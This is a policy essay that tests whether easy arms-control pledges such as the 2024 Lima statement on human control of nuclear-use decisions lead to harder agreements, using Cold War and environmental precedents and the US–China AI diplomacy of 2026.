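The sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" has hardly changed since 1985, but the commitments around it have shrunk. Reagan and Gorbachev paired it with talks on halving their arsenals, and the five powers in 2022 at least mentioned disarmament. In Shenzhen the leaders offered to talk but set no date. One may reasonably conclude that governments now repeat the sentence instead of doing what used to go with it. Hathaway has a similar worry about treaties, that easily earned praise for a promise removes the pressure to act on it.

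Repetition can also weaken a norm by leading people to expect no connection between words and conduct. If a leader affirms in January that nobody can win a nuclear war, makes nuclear threats in February, and signs the same words four years later to a polite reception, rivals learn less from the next signature. Moscow's statement of November 2022 is evidence that the words had not lost all meaning by then, since a government that thought them empty wouldn't have bothered to confirm them under international scrutiny.

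A sentence that leaders have repeated for decades becomes awkward to leave out. Trump's first administration declined to repeat it, and Russian diplomats used the refusal to present Moscow as the more responsible power. If Trump had struck the sentence from the Shenzhen text after five governments had affirmed it in 2022, journalists would have asked why, and planners in other capitals would have wondered whether American policy had changed. Each repetition therefore makes the sentence slightly harder to omit, even though it adds little to what the words convey.

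The cases suggest that the number of times a pledge is repeated matters less than what people do with it between repetitions. European governments repeated their commitment to a united continent for decades, and it had consequences once applicants began to quote it. The Soviet constitution had promised freedom of speech for forty years before the Helsinki groups made the promise embarrassing abroad. The 1985 sentence had the most effect in the autumn of 2022, when frightened governments had a use for it. The leaders repeated it in Shenzhen, but they named nobody to check on it and set no occasion on which others could hold them to it.

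## Whether easy pledges lead to harder agreements

Jake Sullivan's answer in Lima, that "you need to start somewhere", is a common defence of easy agreements. Officials who have negotiated one text know whom to call, can reuse its wording and have seen the other side keep a small promise, so they can then try something more demanding. An essay collection from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, applies this argument to AI. It recommends small practical steps between the United States and China because sweeping agreements look unrealistic, and it cites the hotlines and arms treaties of the Cold War as precedents.

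The rival claim is that easy agreements replace harder ones. On this view, a summit text takes up leaders' limited time and satisfies people who wanted something done, so the pressure for a real constraint fades. According to Lawfare, voluntary measures are popular again because treaties and bans have become politically difficult. This fits either claim, since governments may be doing what they can for now or settling for less.

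A hard agreement that follows an easy one is weak evidence that the easy one led to it, because better relations can produce both. The evidence is stronger if later negotiators reuse the earlier text, people or procedures, and settle the parts already covered faster than the rest. If the easy agreement instead took the place of a harder one, protests and votes in parliament would become less frequent after it, and governments would cite it when they refused to go further.

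### Nuclear weapons in orbit

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, some American officers and analysts proposed bombardment satellites, which would circle the earth with nuclear warheads and release them on command. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025), a history of American space policy, describes how little support they had in Washington. In 1958 the deputy secretary of defence forbade the Air Force to consider such weapons in its plans, and President Eisenhower's science advisers thought them impractical. The Soviet Union was more interested, and in 1961 its engineers began work on a fractional orbital bombardment system. This was a missile that would fly partway around the earth in a low orbit and could approach the United States from the south, where the Americans had no warning radars.

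The American and Soviet governments both said they favoured keeping nuclear weapons out of space, but only as part of a plan for complete disarmament that neither expected to carry out. In the spring of 1962 Canada's foreign minister proposed a separate ban. An American committee recommended opposing it because it provided for no inspections. John F. Kennedy asked whether the two countries could instead declare that they would not put nuclear weapons in space, with each monitoring the other by its own means. "If nothing better can be achieved," he wrote, a declaratory ban might be in America's interest.

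On 5 September 1962 Kennedy's deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, restated existing policy by announcing that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, still objected to a joint declaration with the Soviet Union. They thought that orbital weapons might one day compete with missiles, that a ban without inspections would set a bad precedent, and that Moscow could secretly develop a weapon in the meantime. Kennedy overruled them on 2 October. When American officials approached the Soviet government on 17 October, during the Cuban missile crisis, it replied that the United States would also have to give up its bases in Europe and Asia.

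Moscow dropped that condition within a year. On 19 September 1963 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko said his government was ready for a ban, and on 17 October the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1884, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963). The Assembly welcomed the two countries' stated intention not to station weapons of mass destruction in space. It called on all states to refrain from putting them in orbit, on celestial bodies or in space "in any other manner". The resolution was very short and not binding, and it provided for no inspections.

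Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty in May 1966, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, later recalled that the two sides already agreed on 80 per cent. Buono attributes this largely to the earlier texts on space and Antarctica, which the drafters sometimes copied word for word. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty repeats the resolution's list of forbidden acts almost exactly, but replaces a call to "refrain from placing" weapons in orbit with an undertaking "not to place" them there.

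The negotiators argued instead about matters the resolutions had left open. The Americans wanted full access to any base on the moon at all times, while the Soviets wanted visits only by mutual arrangement. The Soviets also demanded that any country hosting one side's satellite-tracking station offer the same to the other. Each side gave up one of these demands in the autumn, and the two countries and Britain signed the treaty on 27 January 1967.

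| Date | Step | Legal force | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1962 | Gilpatric's speech | None | American orbital weapons |
| October 1963 | Resolution 1884 | None | All states' orbital weapons, with no inspections |
| January 1967 | Outer Space Treaty, Article IV | Binding | The same weapons, plus military bases on the moon |
| June 1979 | SALT II | Signed but never ratified | Fractional-orbit missiles by name, with most of their Soviet launchers to be dismantled |

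### Did the resolution help?

Critics at the time said that the two governments had given up something neither wanted. The Chicago Tribune remarked that there were no "wars of liberation" brewing on Jupiter. The historian Walter McDougall later judged the treaty "all show and no substance" as a means of keeping weapons out of space. The Pentagon's view in 1962 supports these criticisms. Gilpatric had called orbital weapons irrational as military strategy for the foreseeable future.

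The critics' strongest evidence is the Soviet fractional-orbit missile, the one weapon that a signatory did want. The Soviet Union carried out a fully successful test of it two days before the signing ceremony. In November 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the missile public and suggested that it did not break the treaty because it never completed an orbit. Moscow stopped testing it in 1971. According to a report by Russia's strategic missile forces twenty years later, the programme slowed because the United States had no effective missile defence for it to evade, not because of the treaty.

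Defenders of such pledges can point to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep the option of putting weapons in orbit. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, told the Senate in 1967 that psychology and world opinion would restrain a state that was thinking of breaking the Outer Space Treaty. Nobody can test his claim, because orbital weapons weren't worth their cost for decades, so states had little reason to break the treaty anyway.

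The resolution's contribution to the later treaty is clearer. It separated the subject from the disputes over bases and complete disarmament, and it supplied the wording of Article IV. Without it, Johnson would probably still have proposed a treaty in 1966, because both countries were preparing to land on the moon and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 offered another model. But drafting would have taken longer, and Moscow might have brought back its old conditions.

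The two governments may also have reached an unwritten understanding about spy satellites, outside the resolution. Washington wanted the world to distinguish its satellites from weapons in space, and in 1963 Moscow stopped objecting to them. Buono calls this the biggest prize, though he attributes Moscow's shift mainly to its own growing use of such satellites. Both countries later relied on the satellites to check the missile limits in SALT, so this understanding may have been the most useful step toward harder agreements.

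In February 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Two months later Washington and Tokyo asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the duty in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the text, which did not ease American suspicions. Russia called the text one-sided and said it should have covered all weapons in space.

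### The hotline

Diplomats call arrangements such as hotlines confidence-building measures. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) describes them as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths 2010) distinguishes them from arms control because they address states' intentions rather than their capabilities. The term dates from the 1970s, but Britain and the United States had already limited their warships on the Great Lakes and exchanged lists of them after the War of 1812. The Canadian scholar James Macintosh argues that the process of changing a hostile relationship matters more than producing "measures".

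During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to encode, send and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to connect Washington and Moscow with a permanent teletype line. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Johnson explained the movements of American warships near the fighting. They added satellite links in the 1970s and fax machines in the 1980s, so the easy agreement led to improvements in the line.

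It is harder to show that the hotline led to anything else. According to *The UN and Disarmament*, UN Secretary-General U Thant said in 1964 that disarmament had made more progress since the summer of 1963 than in all the UN's earlier years. His evidence included the hotline, a treaty limiting nuclear tests and the resolution on space. All three came within a year after the missile crisis, and the fear it caused probably explains them better than the idea that any one of them led to the others.

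### Incidents at sea

In 1967 American and Soviet warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The damage was slight, but Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that American captains might be allowed to use their weapons. The head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, replied that it was not hard to imagine what would happen if ships started shooting whenever they collided. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea, killing its crew, while flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Moscow agreed to talks in late 1970, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

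Part of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement restated what sailors already did, by requiring captains to observe the international rules for preventing collisions. More than thirty countries had adopted versions of those rules by 1864. Other parts were specific to the two navies. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, lists bans on simulated attacks, on launching objects towards passing ships and on shining lights at a ship's bridge. Naval attachés would pass on complaints, and the two navies would meet every year to review them.

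Incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to a retired American admiral cited by Pedrozo. In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. The agreement may not have caused the fall, since relations were already improving and American forces were leaving Vietnam. The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang, in *Beyond Competition*, thinks the agreement eased no tension and only changed the form of the confrontation. But fewer near-collisions between nuclear-armed ships would be worth having even if the rivalry continued.

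The two sides' behavior when relations worsened is better evidence. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy counted eight violations against one of its ships, the *Harlan County*, in the Barents Sea. The annual review was due in Moscow in May, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing it. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), a Pentagon lawyer named Cifrino argued against postponement because Moscow might claim that Washington had broken the agreement and insist on renegotiating it. He also said the review was the proper place to complain about violations.

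The Americans attended but declined the lavish social programme outside the capital. Their Soviet hosts repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In the same months, Washington shelved SALT II, restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union and organised a boycott of the Moscow Olympics.

In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, and its ships harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that the American commander in the Pacific told the Soviets, "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and they stopped.

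The annual meetings also helped to produce one harder agreement. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships sailing through Soviet waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage. Admirals discussed the incident at the review four months later and made recommendations to their governments. Griffiths credits them with helping to bring about the political settlement of 1989, in which the two countries agreed on how to interpret the law on such passages. This is a clear case of a stepping stone, since the admirals used the existing procedure to address a dispute it had not been set up to decide.

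### Why Beijing could hang up

In 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provided for regular talks on safety at sea but set no rules for ships or aircraft. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Griffiths concludes that the agreement did nothing to prevent or resolve the collision. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, and two of them halted in front of it, forcing an emergency stop.

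Beijing cancelled the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, following a promise that Biden and Xi made at Woodside in November 2023. The two militaries have since met twice a year, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

Pentagon figures suggest that political decisions in Beijing influenced Chinese pilots more than the talks did. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the whole previous decade. The rise began in autumn 2021, while the talks were still running, and the Pentagon later reported a fall that began in late 2023, before the talks resumed.

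Several differences explain why the US-Soviet meetings survived crises and the US-China meetings did not. American and Soviet ships operated close to each other all over the world, so each navy wanted protection from the other's captains. China mostly meets American forces near its own coast and wants them to leave. Rules that make American surveillance safer also make it easier to continue, so Beijing may see some danger as useful. The Chinese military praised the 2026 talks but also used them to denounce "close-in reconnaissance", according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026).

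Status mattered too. Pedrozo argues that the 1972 agreement raised the Soviet navy's prestige at home and abroad by giving it a relationship with the US Navy that the Soviet army lacked. He opposed offering China a similar agreement, partly because he thought it would win the Chinese navy a bigger budget. He also noted that most of the harassment came from fishing boats and civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover.

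The two sets of talks also depended on different people. Cifrino treated the Soviet review as a requirement of the agreement, and the navies ran it themselves. The Chinese navy said that its meeting of November 2026 would help carry out the "important consensus" between the two leaders, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. If the meetings are a sign of good relations between leaders, cancelling them is an obvious way to show that relations are bad.

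In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, retired Chinese colonel Zhou urged both countries to copy the professional contacts that the Americans and Soviets kept up through hostile years. He welcomed the first meeting of a US–Chinese working group on crisis communications in October 2020. The group that held its fourth meeting in November 2026 appears to be the same one, which would mean it has met about once every two years.

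The talks with China have still expanded. In 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, and in 2015 they added rules for encounters in the air. Both sides now use the consultations to review how they apply these rules. The agreement to talk led to an agreement on conduct after sixteen years, although Beijing could still withdraw from the talks, as it did in 2022.

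### Ships and software

Lonergan uses this history to assess the AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. She does not consider them arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development, alter the balance between the two, or include any means of enforcement. She thinks the Cold War record offers some insight into their prospects, but that today's rivalry and the technology itself create new difficulties and opportunities. Both governments see AI as a source of military advantage and also worry about its role in nuclear decisions.

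The comparison with ships fails most clearly on evidence. After a collision at sea, both navies know about it, and each has its captain's account, a log and photographs. If a warning system misreads a radar signal and an officer corrects it, the other country learns nothing unless somebody reports it. An annual review of AI incidents would therefore depend on governments reporting failures in their own command systems, which they would be slow to do.

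It is also less clear who should attend talks about AI. Naval officers of both countries shared a profession and commanded the ships they were discussing. Most advanced AI, however, is built by companies, and the officers who use it may not know why it fails. But an official can discuss a fault in a commercial model without revealing how his country would launch its missiles. Confidence-building may therefore be easier to begin with civilian systems than with the nuclear ones the Lima sentence covers.

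### Do shallow agreements deepen?

Environmental treaties offer more cases than arms control does. Their best-known success began with the Vienna Convention of March 1985, in which governments promised to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but accepted no cuts in the chemicals that damaged it. Two years later they agreed on cuts in the Montreal Protocol, and in 1990 they decided to phase the main chemicals out. The convention gave them a forum and a habit of meeting. But in May 1985 British scientists had reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and chemical companies were soon developing substitutes. Both developments would have pushed governments towards cuts even without the convention.

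*The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000), by George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom, examined the strategy of bringing in as many states as possible with weak commitments and expecting the commitments to grow, which it called "transformational". It found little evidence that environmental agreements built this way ended up deeper than others. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, whose work is the basis of the critics' case, had argued in 1998 that it works better to start with a few states that want deep cooperation and admit others later, because reluctant early members keep the terms weak.

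The selection problem affects these studies too. Governments may choose weak commitments for the problems they find hardest, which would make starting with weak commitments look less effective than it is. The studies also cover treaties with many members, whereas two presidents agreed on the Lima sentence. Two governments have fewer reluctant partners to wait for, but neither of these two has shown much interest in deep cooperation.

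The easy agreements that led to harder ones gave somebody a reason to return to the subject. The Vienna Convention had its conferences, the two navies had their annual review, and a UN committee on outer space had a legal subcommittee that could take up a draft treaty within weeks. Such arrangements don't guarantee progress. The parties to the 1992 convention on climate change have met almost every year, while global emissions have risen by more than half.

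### When an easy agreement relieves the pressure

The best form of the substitution argument works even if everyone acts in good faith. Governments accept hard limits mainly when people are frightened or angry, and those feelings don't last. An agreement that removes the most visible part of a problem can calm them while the rest of the problem continues.

That is roughly what happened with nuclear tests. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a complete ban. Doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing hampered the talks, and the moratorium collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). When the United States resumed testing in the atmosphere in 1962, 3,000 people protested in Tokyo and police arrested more than 300 at the American embassy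 in London. That July, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific, which lit up the sky over Hawaii.

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the two superpowers could not agree on how to inspect them. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout, and the National Security Archive (2003) describes it as a significant success for public health. But it also eased the worldwide anxiety that had sustained the campaign for a full ban.

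Kennedy promised an active programme of underground testing to win the Joint Chiefs' support for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The United States then carried out more than 600 further nuclear explosions, well over half its total. Governments did not adopt a complete ban until 1996.

The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy, is a purer example of a symbolic agreement. France's foreign minister, Aristide Briand, had suggested a pact between France and the United States alone. The American secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, feared that this would amount to an alliance, so he proposed opening it to all countries. The result gave peace campaigners a treaty but did not guarantee France's security against Germany. The US Senate approved the pact by 85 votes to 1 in January 1929, and within a month it voted to build fifteen cruisers.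 Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro have argued that the pact mattered later, because prosecutors relied on it to try German leaders for waging aggressive war, but it did not protect France from invasion in 1940.

In both cases, the loss depends on whether the harder agreement was within reach. Let *E* be the value of the easy agreement and *H* the additional value of the harder one. Let *q* be the chance of reaching the harder agreement if nobody makes the easy one, and *r* the chance if they do. The easy agreement is worth making when

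*E* > (*q* − *r*) × *H*

Suppose the harder agreement is worth twenty times as much as the easy one. The easy agreement then does net harm only if it lowers the chance of the harder one by more than five percentage points. If that chance was 3 per cent to begin with, it cannot fall that far. If it was 30 per cent and falls to 20, the expected loss is twice the value of the easy agreement.

The alliance France wanted was probably never possible, because the U.S. Senate would not have approved it. A complete test ban was a more realistic possibility. By early 1963 Moscow had offered three inspections a year on each country's territory and Washington had reduced its demand to seven, though the two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work.

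A harder agreement was very unlikely in Lima, since China had refused a broader text two months earlier, so the presidents gave up little by settling for one sentence. The sentence could do harm later if rules for warning systems became possible and officials cited it as proof that the two countries had already dealt with the subject.

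## What the 2024 statement has changed so far

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. The Lima sentence was just over two years old when they held their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is early to judge a promise meant to restrain governments for decades, but each way that defenders say such pledges work implies something about what should have happened in those two years.

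| What the pledge is supposed to do | What should have followed Lima if it did |
|---|---|
| Reveal intentions | China states the principle in other settings, and its later choices fit it |
| Coordinate expectations | Both governments keep using the phrase and mean the same thing by it |
| Make reversal costlier | Officials or legislators quote the pledge when they argue over new systems |
| Strengthen a norm | Other nuclear powers adopt the principle, or make excuses for not adopting it |
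| Lead to harder agreements | Later texts build on the sentence |

Some of these things have partly happened, but it is harder to tell whether they would have happened without the statement Biden and Xi agreed on.

### What the leaders said at later summits

The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* noted in May 2026, eighteen months after the 2024 statement, that hardly any cooperation had followed it. That month Trump visited Beijing, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. China announced this before the White House formally did, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Two years earlier, Washington had been the side asking for talks and statements.

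The roles looked even more reversed in September, when Xi came to Washington. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi then called at the White House for AI to develop "always under human control", as the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reported. China had used the phrase about weapons since 2021, but Xi was talking about AI in general. He did not apply the phrase to nuclear weapons, though he had in Lima.

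The list that Beijing published afterwards, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), does not mention human control. Its seventh item is an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet announced the same dialogue and channel but called the subject "super intelligence", or SI, a term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list still uses "AI".

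The two accounts of Shenzhen differ more. On 20 November Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. In it Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but Xinhua does not report that Trump agreed.

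| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Do the AI passages name nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same sentence | Yes, in both |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Bessent informally confirm talks on AI | Government dialogue on AI | No |
| Washington, September 2026 | SI dialogue and incident channel | AI dialogue and incident channel | No |
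| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions, no autonomy for major actions | Xi: AI should always remain under human control | No |

Bessent's formula is wider than the Lima sentence because it also covers conventional operations. A nuclear launch is a major military action, so anyone who kept to his version would also keep machines from launching nuclear weapons on their own. But his version is weaker, because the presidents in Lima affirmed human *control* over a decision, while Bessent spoke of humans being *involved* in decisions that the machine makes. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation without checking it is involved. Bessent also changed the scope during the interview, from "any military decisions" to "major" ones and then to the launch of a major operation. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always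 be* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. They would also have to settle which operations count as major.

The agreement also has less standing than the Lima one, since neither government put it in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The evidence for it is a television interview with a finance minister. Frudd (2026) asked the White House for more detail for the Epoch Times article *Bessent* and had no reply by publication, though Trump had spoken of "joint guardrails" at a press conference.

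It seems likely that the two men had a friendly conversation about keeping people in charge and that Bessent made it sound more definite than it was. China's silence doesn't necessarily mean that he invented the agreement, since Beijing's first account of Lima also left out points that its second account restored a few hours later. Beijing could also easily have endorsed Bessent's formula, because its 2021 paper already said that weapon systems must be under human control. The two governments had evidently agreed on the wording before Lima but not before Shenzhen.

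On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued the joint declaration repeating that nobody can win a nuclear war. The declaration does not mention human control, which would have fitted naturally beside that sentence. According to Jake Sullivan, Russia had opposed similar language in the past, so Putin's presence may explain the omission. Even so, the American and Chinese governments had already accepted the principle, and it is missing from the one nuclear text their leaders signed in 2026.

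This is poor evidence for coordination. If both governments had come to expect each other to use the Lima wording, their officials would have used it when the subject came up again. They kept the general idea but not the wording, which was all that Lima had settled.

### American law and Chinese papers

Five weeks after the Lima statement, the United States wrote human control of nuclear weapons into law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed on 23 December 2024, makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These safeguards include the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

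The act's wording is much closer to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review than to the Lima statement, although the timing suggests a link to Lima. The act covers the execution of a nuclear order and the checking of messages from commanders, neither of which the Lima sentence mentions. The review's promise extended to the steps before and after the decision. Congress also had its own interest in the matter. In April 2023 four members had introduced a bill to forbid spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The 2024 provision would very probably have passed without Lima. It is a statement of policy with no penalty attached, so a president who ignored it would face an awkward argument more than a legal obstacle.

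Trump has not disowned the principle. In September 2025 Politico quoted an official saying that the administration supported keeping nuclear weapons under human control. This slightly helps the defenders' case, since Trump discarded much of what Biden had said about AI. But the official may have been describing a policy much older than Lima. Less than three weeks before Lima, General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, had said that AI should help his staff but must never make decisions for them.

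Outside nuclear weapons, the administration wants more autonomy. On 30 September 2026, five days after Xi left Washington, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. Nothing in the Lima sentence rules this out, and Bessent's word "major" allows for it too. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, had introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress had not passed either by late November. A senator who wants such a law could quote what an American president affirmed to China's leader, but so far the argument in Washington has been about accountability, soldiers' skills and technological leadership.

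China has published less. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, it largely repeated its general call from 2021 for governments to be prudent with military AI and keep weapons under human control. If a Chinese officer had used Xi's words in Lima to object to a new system, outsiders would not know.

### Votes at the United Nations

In autumn 2025, both governments had a chance to repeat the principle before the UN General Assembly when Mexico proposed the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The resolution passed the committee that handles disarmament by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

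In the resolution, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). These systems include the networks that warn leaders of an attack and the links that carry orders to the crews, so the demand covers much more than the "decision to use" in the Lima sentence.

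The United States voted against the text. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or opposed it. China was not among the nine opponents in the United Nations record, so it must have abstained.

The United States voted no even though its own 2022 promise was much like the one in the resolution. France had made the same promise and also voted no in committee. Both governments had other reasons to object. The resolution opens by reaffirming that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, which no government that relies on deterrence likes to endorse. The Trump administration also dislikes UN rules on AI. On the same day it opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN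 Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's complaint that the broader text risked creating "a global governance regime". Russia also voted against the broader resolution, while China neither opposed it nor abstained.

A government's vote on resolution 80/23 is weak evidence of whether it plans to automate its launches, because the United States and France refused to support the resolution although they had published commitments close to its text. It would be a mistake for a Chinese planner to read the American vote, or for an American to read China's abstention, as a sign of plans to automate.

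China's abstention fits its earlier preference for the narrow Lima wording over the broader Seoul text. The Lima sentence looks more like the limit of what Beijing will accept than the start of a change in Chinese policy. If policy had been changing, supporting the resolution would have been a natural next step, especially as China would have gained a diplomatic advantage over Washington while giving up very little.

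Mennesson and Harjani think the resolution has set up an important platform for talks among many countries on the role people should play in these systems. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes it as a cautious step, but one limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The Lima statement did not produce the majority behind the resolution, since Mexico and the other governments without nuclear weapons had wanted such rules for their own reasons.

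The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had another opportunity at their review conference in spring 2026. The conference closed on 22 May without an agreed document, although the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The five recognised nuclear powers therefore had no common text in which to confirm human control.

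On 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, told the UN disarmament committee that India supports the principle that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). His statement has the same narrow scope as the Lima sentence. With India, five of the nine nuclear-armed states have now publicly accepted the principle in some form, which is roughly what we would expect if the norm were spreading.

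It is doubtful that much of this came from Lima. The article links India's statement to the Pact for the Future, a UN agreement adopted two months before Lima, and to wider anxiety about AI. India also has its own reasons to present itself as a responsible nuclear power, and it has long promised not to use its weapons first. The defenders' best argument is that China's acceptance made the position easier for India to endorse, because doing so no longer meant joining a Western campaign.

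### Warning systems and faster decisions

There is no public evidence that the United States or China has given a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons. That was also true before the Lima statement, so two years of continued restraint show little about whether the pledge has had an effect. Perry World House adds that armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an effect on equipment is unlikely to have appeared yet even if the pledge is working.

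The changes so far are in the stages around the decision to launch. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that Chinese satellites could detect a missile launch within about 90 seconds and pass a warning to a command centre within three or four minutes. It said China was moving towards a posture in which it could fire back before incoming warheads landed. Such a posture doesn't require AI, but it leaves people less time to check whether the warning is real. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI so that they can decide and act faster than an opponent. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions must remain with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

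All of this is compatible with the Lima sentence as long as a leader gives the order. According to Perry World House, governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but they have still made no formal commitment to renounce one. Both points support the critics, since the presidents ruled out a system neither wanted, without making a formal commitment, while competition continued in warning and decision support.

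### The AI dialogue and the incident line

The September 2026 package is the strongest candidate for an agreement that followed from Lima. It consists of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct line for incidents. According to the Chinese ministry's list, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The line's function is still vague. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, noted that the White House document did not specify how the line would operate, which agencies would run it or which incidents would call for its use. Infostart, a Hungarian news site, reported that the earlier talks had concerned AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Before the summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington had predicted a hotline. He told the Los Angeles Times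 that its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it. Those conditions matter because Beijing has left American calls unanswered before.

Beijing's list promised the next exchange in November, and the White House said "by November". Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then talked about AI, but neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor the coverage of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of officials or reports that the line had opened. The November exchange may have consisted of the presidents' own conversation.

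There is little sign that the negotiators built this package on Lima. The September texts do not contain the Lima sentence. The lead American official, the treasury secretary, was not in government in 2024 and discussed AI with his Chinese counterpart for economic affairs. The presidents had created no procedure in Lima for the negotiators to reuse. Fudan University traces the dialogue to the Woodside meeting and the Geneva talks, which both came before Lima.

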